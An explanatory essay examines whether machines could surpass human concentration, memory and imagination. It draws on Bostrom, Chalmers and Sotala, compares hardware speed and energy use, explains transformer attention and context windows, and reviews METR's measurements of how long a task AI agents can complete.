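# Could a machine exceed human concentration, memory and imagination?

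## The claim and its parts

The human brain is fixed in size, tires within hours, holds only a few items at once, loses most of what passes through it, and sits in one body with one point of view. Many writers on artificial intelligence argue that a machine without these limits could concentrate longer, remember more and imagine further than any person, and could therefore be far more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has done much to spread the idea. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) thought that people might one day build a superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. His reasons were faster processing, designs and learning algorithms that might be better than the brain's, and the ease of copying a machine together with everything it knows.

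Laid out as an argument, the claim has four premises.

1. Biological constraints hold human faculties down.
2. Those constraints do not bind machines.
3. The faculties matter to intelligence, so a mind that had much more of them would be much more intelligent.
4. Nothing else caps machines near the human level.

If all four premises are true, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which premise is false.

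That biology holds people back is the least contentious of the four, but it is easy to overstate, because some of the difficulty people face comes from the problem rather than the brain. Only the difficulty that comes from the brain counts in the machine's favor. Digital machines also have constraints of their own. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists the advantages of digital machines but adds that analog computation, which brains partly rely on, could in principle use less energy.

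The premise that the faculties matter is open to question, because a limit can be useful. Genewein and colleagues report an argument for this from N. Lawrence. People process a great deal internally but take in and give out information slowly. Lawrence argues that this bottleneck forces them to build compact abstractions and deep internal models, because they could not otherwise predict, plan or communicate. A machine with fast input and output might never need such abstractions and so might never form them. Genewein and colleagues answer that machines trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

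The last premise is supported mostly by arguments against a natural ceiling on intelligence at the human level. Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), as quoted on organism.earth, says there is "no reason to suppose" that humans are at the peak of what biology allows. Bostrom suggests that humans, as the first species able to start a technological civilization, may be close to the least intelligent species that could have done it. Chalmers's philosophical analysis *The Singularity* (2010) adds that human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near the limits of what physics permits. These arguments are good, but they do not rule out other ceilings, such as the time that experiments take or the difficulty of certain problems.

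A premise may hold for memory and fail for invention. The argument therefore has to be tested one faculty at a time.

### Intelligence, concentration, imagination

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, takes this definition from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also gave it a mathematical form, and thinks it captures the core of most others. It is broad enough to include social intuition, creativity and wisdom, which all help in achieving goals and which Bostrom explicitly counts alongside "book-smarts". It also concerns results. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behavior, so a system with superintelligent outputs qualifies whether or not it is conscious. This sets aside a large philosophical dispute, but the claim about faculties does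 not depend on resolving it.

Fixing one meaning of "intelligence" matters because writers have often shifted between several. The main complaint of *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's book, is that the book devotes no substantial space to what intelligence is and that Bostrom uses three quite different conceptions of it. A writer who shifts between meanings can establish superiority in one sense of the word and then draw conclusions that need another.

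Everyday words for the faculties cause a similar problem because some of them cover two abilities. "Concentration" can mean holding the parts of a problem in mind at once or staying on the problem without lapse. The first depends on working memory, the small store of items a mind can keep and manipulate at once. A night watchman needs a great deal of staying power and hardly any working memory, while someone multiplying two large numbers in their head needs a lot of working memory but little staying power. "Imagination" can mean simulating events that have not happened or inventing new ideas. A driver who pictures what will happen if the car ahead brakes is simulating and need not invent anything. A machine could be far ahead of people in one ability of either pair and behind them in the other.

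### Where the claim comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion".

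People remember the paper for that passage, but it also compares human and machine faculties. Good wrote that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while humans have more imagination. Good then qualified this by noting that much of what takes imagination in an amateur chess player is routine for a master, so a machine might look imaginative to many observers, even to its own programmer. Good estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and noted that computers of the 1960s could already store that many. But Good thought the "near magic" of human memory lay in finding the right item at the right moment.

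Good also argued that machine intelligence need not stop at the human level. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone able to build such a machine could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. The figure is a guess, but nearly every later version of the argument includes the idea behind it, that designers can add more of whatever made the machine work, which parents cannot do with a child's brain.

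Three decades later, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it has experiences. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are much worse than a person at some things, such as holding a real-time conversation.

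Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into explicit premises. "AI" stands for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop prevents it. The argument relies on machines designing machines and largely leaves open which faculties would improve. Someone could accept either this argument or the claim that machines might have better memories than people while doubting the other.

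Sotala supplied the list of advantages that Chalmers's argument lacked. The paper covers digital minds, which run as software, whether people designed them from scratch or copied them from a human brain ("uploads"). It sorts their possible advantages into hardware, self-improvement, cooperation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Some of these directly concern concentration. Sotala suggests that even if extra processors could not make a mind faster, they might still give it something like a larger working memory, so that it could pursue more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision.

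Bostrom's 2014 book brought the inventory to a wide readership, and Genewein and colleagues updated it in 2026. Their list has six entries: speed of input and output, speed of internal processing, working memory and memorization, independence from any particular computer, perfect copying, and the sharing of experience between copies. Some of these already described existing machines. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books in seconds and have memorized large parts of the internet. They also set a higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom, reserving the term for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Their example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. A machine that greatly exceeds the best individuals, and so counts as superintelligent in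 the sense used here, could therefore fail to meet their definition.

### Three ways to be superintelligent

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms a superintelligence might take. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarizes the definitions in its entries *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a software copy of a human brain running ten thousand times faster than the original. In the passage, which Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes at length, such a mind watches a dropped teacup sink toward the carpet over several hours. (For a fall from table height the arithmetic gives a little over one hour, which is still time to read a paper or two.)

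A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current system. Bostrom imagines a "MegaEarth" with so many people that 700,000 with the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein would be alive at once, if one person in ten billion has such gifts. No inhabitant needs to be cleverer than people are now.

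A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Its advantage over people would resemble the advantage people have over other animals. A chimpanzee could not understand a legal contract even with more time or the help of other chimpanzees, because it lacks the capacity for complex language. A quality superintelligence would likewise have capacities that people lack.

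Not everyone would count all three forms as superintelligence. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so on his view a mind that only runs faster is no more intelligent. Including the collective form also fits poorly with Bostrom's earlier refusal to count the scientific community as a superintelligence. Bostrom would probably reply to Chalmers that the forms differ less in the long run than at the start, since any one of them could eventually develop the other two.

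Bostrom lists ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software, to explain why machines should be able to take any of these forms. The research group AI Impacts reprints the list as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

| Kind | Advantage | What it consists in |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Speed of computational elements | Electronic components operate far faster than neurons |
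| Hardware | Internal communication speed | Signals travel faster, so one mind could spread over a much larger volume |
| Hardware | Number of computational elements | A computer can fill a warehouse; a brain has to fit a skull |
| Hardware | Storage capacity | Working memory and long-term memory could both be larger, and access quicker |
| Hardware | Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Processors do not tire as brains do, and designers can add millions of sensors |
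| Software | Editability | Changing a program and observing the effect is easier than changing a brain |
| Software | Duplicability | Copying is quick, and each copy starts with what the original knew |
| Software | Goal coordination | Copies with a common goal avoid the conflicts of human groups |
| Software | Memory sharing | Copies can exchange memories and skills as files |
| Software | New modules, modalities and algorithms | A machine could have dedicated circuits for programming or engineering, as brains have for vision |

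### The machines that supply the evidence

Digital minds were hypothetical when Bostrom compiled the list, but much of the evidence now comes from language models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units, that engineers train to predict text. During training, the network predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that govern how strongly the units affect one another. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the parameters hold what the model has learned, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The context window is the text the model can take into account at once, including the user's request, any accompanying documents and the model's own output so far. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps. In a typical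 agent, the model writes a command, other software runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model writes the next command.

Comparing a model's parameters to long-term memory and its context window to working memory is useful as a first guide. But Bostrom warned that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's RAM would be misleading, and the same caution applies to the context window.

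### Possible, actual, imminent

People who talk about "superhuman AI" may be making any of three claims: that a machine far more intelligent than any person is possible in principle, that such a machine will arrive soon, or that today's systems already surpass people. The four premises bear only on the first claim.

Forecasts have been poor evidence either way. Chalmers reports that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in 1996, expected the singularity by 2021. Chalmers himself was more cautious. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Good's missed date is not evidence that the machine is impossible, and the rapid progress since then is not enough to show how far progress can go.

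Today's systems are better evidence, though their successes prove more than their failures. If an existing machine outdoes every person at some task, then no argument from the nature of computers can show that this is impossible. A superintelligence would need such strengths together and in nearly every domain, and Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. A failure shows only that one design, with one kind of training, falls short. It counts against the possibility only if its cause would hold back any machine, and finding the cause is usually harder than measuring the failure.

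## Speed and size of the thinking hardware

Bostrom lists speed first among the advantages of machines, and the gap between single components is enormous. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, he says that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibers carry signals at 120 meters a second or less, but processors can communicate by light, which travels 300 million meters a second.

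Because neurons are slow, anything a person does in under a second can involve at most a hundred or so steps in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once, which suits recognizing a face but not doing a long calculation. Adding up or sorting a thousand numbers takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour, according to *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016). Sandberg thinks living neurons could also do the job quickly if someone wired them up for it. People are slow at it partly because deliberate thought represents information in a far more roundabout way than the neural circuits beneath it.

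### How large a mind could be

Signal speed also limits size, because distant parts of a mind must exchange signals quickly to work as one. Bostrom asks how large a system can be if a signal must be able to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way. At 120 meters a second, a signal covers 0.6 meters in 5 milliseconds, so the mind has to fit in a sphere of that diameter, with a volume of about 0.11 cubic meters. At the speed of light, the sphere could be 1,500 kilometers across, with a volume of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic meters. Bostrom gives 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic meters, which matches signals at about 70% of the speed of light, roughly their speed in glass fiber. On either figure, the mind could be the size of a dwarf planet.

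But a mind that large could not also be very fast. To keep the same delay relative to its own pace, a mind running ten thousand times faster than a person's would need its signals to make the round trip in one microsecond. At the speed of light, that limits it to a sphere 150 meters across, which still has room for a great deal of hardware.

The human brain is a little over a liter in volume, far below the 110 liters that the fastest nerve fibers would allow. Bostrom says the most obvious limits on the number of neurons are the skull and the energy supply, and that cooling, development time and signal delays may also limit it. It is unclear how much extra size adds to intelligence. Sotala cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, but a sperm whale's brain is five times as large as a human's.

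### The ten-thousand-fold argument

A transistor does much less in one switch than a neuron does in one spike, so a machine whose components are ten million times faster would not necessarily think ten million times faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that a machine needs hundreds of transistors to represent the state of one neuron, and that those transistors have to change state a thousand times in a row for every spike, as would happen if a pulse met 999 influences along its path and each altered the effect of the next. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could complete that sequence a million times a second. The fastest neurons, by their figure, fire about a hundred times a second, so the machine would be ten thousand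 times faster.

The calculation covers only what a spike transmits and leaves out the processing that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this and say that scientists have no agreed figure for that processing, but they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand further steps in sequence. Even if it took ten thousand, the machine would still be about 900 times faster than the brain.

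A weaker point is the assumption that the machine has separate circuits for every neuron, all working at once. At 500 transistors each, a hundred billion neurons would need 50 trillion transistors, not counting the thousands of synapses on each neuron. Ordinary computers have far fewer circuits, so each circuit would have to handle many neurons in turn, and much of the time would go to fetching data from memory. How fast such a computer could run a mind depends on the total amount of computation, which nobody knows. Sotala's survey includes estimates from 10¹¹ operations a second for a mind of efficient design to 10²⁵ for a faithful copy of a brain. One reason for the spread, according to Sandberg, is that a detailed model of a neuron takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while a simplified one that behaves much the same takes 13.

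Better algorithms can matter more than faster hardware. Sotala reports that performance on one production-planning problem improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with faster hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. So the ten-thousand-fold argument is a good reason to think that fast thought is physically possible, but it cannot be used to predict how fast any particular machine will think.

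### When extra processors stop helping

Recent gains in computing power have come mostly from using more processors at once, and these help only with work that can be divided. Amdahl's law, which Sotala sets out, gives the speed-up from *n* processors as

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

where *f* is the fraction of the original running time that the processors can share. Suppose *f* is 0.95. Ten processors then make the program 6.9 times faster, a hundred make it 16.8 times faster and a thousand 19.6 times. No number of processors can make it 20 times faster, because the remaining 5% still takes as long as before.

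John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people usually give a larger machine a larger problem, and that as the data grow, it is mainly the divisible part of the work that grows with them. If one processor spends 5 minutes on indivisible work and 95 minutes on divisible work, a hundred processors can finish the same job in about 6 minutes. If they run for the full 100 minutes instead, they can do 9,500 minutes' worth of divisible work, about 95 times what one processor could do in that time. Extra processors would therefore help a mind consider more possibilities at once, but they wouldn't help it finish a fixed chain of reasoning sooner, because each step has to wait for the last.

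Genewein and colleagues count both kinds of gain as faster internal processing, and argue that these gains give machines a major advantage over brains, even with diminishing returns. Sotala calculates that a mind with 10% more sequential speed than a rival gains more than an extra month every year.

### How fast current models read and write

In practice, language models take in text much faster than people read it. The research group Epoch AI measured how long models took to begin replying to a prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, took about 15 seconds with a prompt of 850,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 640,000 English words. A person reading at a typical 240 words a minute would need more than 40 hours. Epoch AI told the models to reply only with "OK", so the test timed their intake of the text and not their understanding of it.

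Writing is much slower. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recorded about 54 tokens a second for the OpenAI model of that name, released in September 2026. The firm has since begun including the wait before the first token, as described in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, and its newer figures for the model run from 45 to 49. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 69 tokens a second in the firm's tests. Special hardware can generate tokens far faster, as the table shows. The table's word counts assume three-quarters of a word per token, and the human rates are rough averages.

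| Reader or writer | Tokens per second | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Person reading | | 240 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol reading a long prompt | 56,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Person typing | | 40 |
| Person speaking | | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra writing | 54 | 2,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol writing in Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | up to 34,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 writing on Cerebras chips | 981 | 44,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B writing on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 765,000 |

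A model reads a prompt quickly because the whole prompt is there from the start, so the hardware can work on many tokens in parallel. When the model writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so it has to produce them one at a time. For every token, the hardware reads the model's parameters from memory again. It does only about two operations per byte read, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

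A faster chip helps less than its specifications suggest. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compared Nvidia chips as they ran models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for one user at a time. The H100 can in principle read memory 11 times as fast as the cheaper L4. But it reached only 27% of its peak rate while the L4 reached 81%, so it was actually less than four times as fast. Large models also lose time because they have to run on several chips that constantly exchange small messages. For this reason, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) recommends work on memory and on delays between chips rather than on raw computing power.

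The fastest systems in the table get around the memory problem by keeping the parameters close to the circuits that use them. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service on these chips that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than normal. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, ran 6.7 times faster on Cerebras than on the next-fastest cloud service. Better software can also speed up ordinary graphics chips. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that GPT-6 Astra ran up to eight times faster. The company Taalas builds a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, into the chip itself, and CNX Software (2026) notes that the chip works only with that model.

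Writing speed also limits thinking speed, because many models work through a problem in text before they answer. GPT-6 Astra begins its answer after about 3 seconds at its lowest effort setting and about 200 seconds at its highest. The extra work raises its score on Artificial Analysis's index of intelligence tests from 43 to 57. With faster writing, the model could give the better answer sooner or do more reasoning in the same time.

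When a model writes faster, the whole task speeds up by less, as Amdahl's law predicts, because an agent also has to wait for programs to run and web pages to load. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports a test by Cerebras of its own service on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks. Output can be up to 14 times faster, but the tasks finished only 5.6 times faster. If the model wrote 14 times faster throughout, then writing took about 88% of the original time, and even instant writing would make these tasks less than nine times faster.

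Very long prompts can also slow a model's reading. In the traditional design, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Epoch AI found that an extra 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds to GPT-5.6 Sol's reading time in a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds in one of a million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the added time stayed at about 0.13 seconds, so the slowdown depends on the model's design.

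### Energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg reports a rough calculation by Karlheinz Meier of where the energy goes. A hundred billion neurons, each firing once a second at 10⁻¹⁰ joules a spike, use 10 watts. A quadrillion synapses, each receiving one signal a second at 10⁻¹⁴ joules, use another 10. Neurons can fire 200 times a second in bursts, but if they averaged more than about three spikes a second each, the brain would use more energy than it normally does.

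The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the brain's abilities would need more than 10 terawatts, which he estimated was about half of what humanity used at the time. Sandberg replied that this figure implies 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than most estimates of what the brain does, and that one can get "any answer you want" by choosing the number of operations. His main objection was that a machine need not imitate neurons. A computer can sort a list without simulating a person sorting it, and uses far less energy than the simulation would.

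A machine can already produce text using less energy than a brain. The Taalas server draws 2.5 kilowatts, as much as 125 brains. Even if it used all of that power to serve one user at 17,000 tokens a second, it would use about 0.2 joules a word. A person speaking at 150 words a minute uses about 8 joules of brain energy a word. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because a small model writes worse text than most people could and the speaker's brain is also busy seeing, balancing and breathing. Larger models need more energy for each word.

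The brain is impressively efficient, but the body cannot supply it with much more power. Sandberg notes that the brain is already fairly hard to cool, because the blood that carries off its heat arrives at body temperature. A data center's operator can add power and cooling as long as the results justify the cost.

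## Concentration: holding a problem in mind and staying on it

Speed alone does not help a mind hold a whole problem at once or stay on it. Someone who thought ten times faster but could hold no more in mind would still lose track of a long argument, and would do so sooner.

### Four chunks and a long watch

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory. Nelson Cowan reviewed the evidence in 2001 and put the number nearer four when experimenters stop people from rehearsing or grouping the items. The items are "chunks", units that a person already knows as a whole. The letters B, B, C, F, B, I, U, S, A are easier to hold as BBC, FBI and USA than as nine separate letters. Capacity therefore depends partly on what a person has learned. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) notes that chess masters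 recall positions in chunks that novices lack.

Concentration also declines over time. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could keep a reliable watch, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, even steps and responded whenever it jumped two steps at once. In a two-hour session, they missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour than during it. The task takes no skill and hardly any working memory, so the decline seems to come from the watching itself.

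Lack of sleep makes concentration worse. Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found in 1997 that people who had been awake for 17 hours did about as badly on a tracking task as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. But rest cures fatigue, and people can keep returning to a problem for years. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he announced a proof.

### Ten bits a second

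People also act on information very slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behavior carries about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister ran no experiments of their own. According to Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they searched world records and a century of studies for measurements of how fast people perform various activities. They then worked out how many different actions a person could have taken in the measured time, ignoring differences that do not matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

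An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 11.8 bits per second.

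Zheng and Meister tested whether people could take in more if they did not have to remember it. They looked at a contest in which people memorize a shuffled deck of cards and begin to recall it only five minutes after first seeing it. The record holder memorized 226 bits in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. Having to remember for minutes instead of seconds did not lower the rate.

The senses take in far more information than the brain acts on. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and one eye, with six million cones, can take in about 1.6 billion. The brain acts on roughly one bit in every hundred million. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to the senses working in parallel while deliberate thought goes one step at a time. People at a party can follow only one conversation at once, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another.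 This is possibly because brains first evolved to steer a body, which can only go one way at a time.

The figure of 10 bits per second is only rough. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 for memorizing binary digits to as many as 50 for recognizing objects. It gives 13 for listening to English and 39 for speech in 17 languages. Speakers do not transmit three times what listeners take in, so most of that difference must come from how researchers count the information in speech.

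Critics also object to what the estimate leaves out. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, in a comment reported by Xie and Alanwar, accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes a similar point about the Rubik's cube. A skilled solver may choose a new turn only a few times a second, but every turn takes finely timed adjustments of grip and muscle, which the estimate leaves out. Meister replies, in Neith's article, that he knows of no case in which unconscious processing let someone learn or respond much faster than the estimate allows.

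The dispute matters less for concentration, because both sides accept that deliberate thought is slow. GPT-6 Astra writes 2,400 words a minute, which is 200 bits per second if calculated the same way as the typist's rate, or twenty times the human rate. But its speed doesn't show whether it can keep a long problem in mind.

### How a language model attends to its context

Language models relate the parts of a text to one another through a mechanism called attention. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues built a model around it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and most language models since have used some version of it.

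Suppose a model must continue the sentence "Maria thanked Tom because he". It represents each token as a long list of numbers. It updates the list for "he" in four steps to work out what the word refers to.

1. For every token, the model computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Training has set the parameters it uses for this. The query represents what kind of information would help at that position, the key represents what kind of information the token offers, and the value is the information itself.
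2. The model compares the query for "he" with the key of each token so far. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by √*d*, where *d* is the length of a key. The division keeps the scores from growing too large when keys are long. A high score means a good match.
3. It converts the scores into weights by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. This operation, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes them add up to one.
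4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results and uses the total to update the list for "he".

If "Tom" scores 4, "Maria" 2 and "thanked" 0, and we ignore the other words, the weights are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The list for "he" now contains mostly information about Tom, so the model can sensibly continue with "had fixed her bicycle".

In symbols, the whole operation is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

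where *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one row for each token's query, key and value. The ᵀ turns the rows of *K* into columns, so that multiplying the tables compares every query with every key. When a model generates text, each token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. A large model performs many such operations side by side, in units known as heads, and repeats them through dozens of layers, so later layers can build on what earlier ones have found.

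For a text of *n* tokens, each head makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons. That is about 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million. The model also has to store the keys and values. A model with 80 layers might store eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, with 128 two-byte numbers in each key or value. One token then takes up about 330 kilobytes, and a million tokens take up about 330 gigabytes.

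Designers can reduce the computation and memory required by restricting some layers to recent text or by compressing older text into a fixed-size summary. But that summary has to leave things out, so the model loses some of its advantage over human memory.

### A million tokens and four chunks

A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words exactly as they were written. Comparing that number with the four chunks a person can hold in mind overstates the machine's advantage, because a chunk is much more than a word. A mathematician can hold a theorem as one chunk and draw on everything they know about it.

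The window resembles working memory in some ways. It holds the material for the current task, any item in it can affect how the model treats a later one, and its contents are gone when the task ends unless something else stores them. Unlike the contents of working memory, the text does not fade, and an interruption does not push it out. The drawback is that a false start, which a person can drop, also stays in the window and can influence everything that follows unless the model or the software around it clears it.

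The number of layers in a model also limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it produces a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results, much as a person does on paper.

A large window also doesn't ensure that the model will use the right part of it. Because the weights add up to one, every irrelevant token takes a little weight from the relevant ones. Suppose only one token matters, and its score is 10 higher than that of every other token. Among a thousand tokens it gets 96% of the weight, but among a million it gets only 2%, because the others together receive far more. To get back to 96%, it would need to score about 7 points higher. This isn't an absolute barrier, since a model can learn to make such sharp distinctions and has many heads with which to search, but longer texts require a better match.

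*NoLiMa* (2025), by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, tested whether models could find a relevant sentence hidden in a long text when it shared no distinctive words with the question. For example, the sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask which character had been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% with short texts but 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of what its window could hold. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the size of this drop doesn't tell us how current models would perform, but they too may be unable to use all the text they can accept.

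### How long a task models can finish

Tests of this kind measure whether a model can find something, which is only part of concentration. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) treat attention as one of ten key cognitive faculties and define it as the ability to focus on particular stimuli, thoughts or task demands. They find large gaps in the existing tests of attention in AI. Much of the evidence on whether machines can stay on a problem is therefore indirect and comes from their success at long tasks.

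The evaluation group METR has collected most of that evidence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to predict an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

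In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. Such a task requires both holding a problem in mind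 and staying on it.

The horizons are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. The tasks used included 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that errors in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The trend is more certain than any one horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

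Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, even though both are tenfold increases.

Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's more open-ended tests. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for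 an employee. These are serious weaknesses, but they may well come from poor judgment rather than poor concentration, since a model can stay on a task to the end and still make something nobody wants.

### The arithmetic of lapses

An even chance of success is not good enough for most work. How far the horizon shrinks when people demand more reliability depends on why agents fail. In the simplest model, an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however long it has been working. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is then

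*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With *h* at 27 hours, the formula gives these results.

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

To succeed 99% of the time on a 27-hour task, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 1,860 hours, close to a full year of human work.

METR's data do not fit this model well. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR runs each task six times. If lapses struck at random, GPT-5 would succeed in all six runs on only one in 64 tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures must therefore come from something about the task, such as a skill GPT-5 lacks. Someone who knows which tasks an agent can handle may be able to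 trust it with much longer tasks than the table suggests. METR has not measured a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

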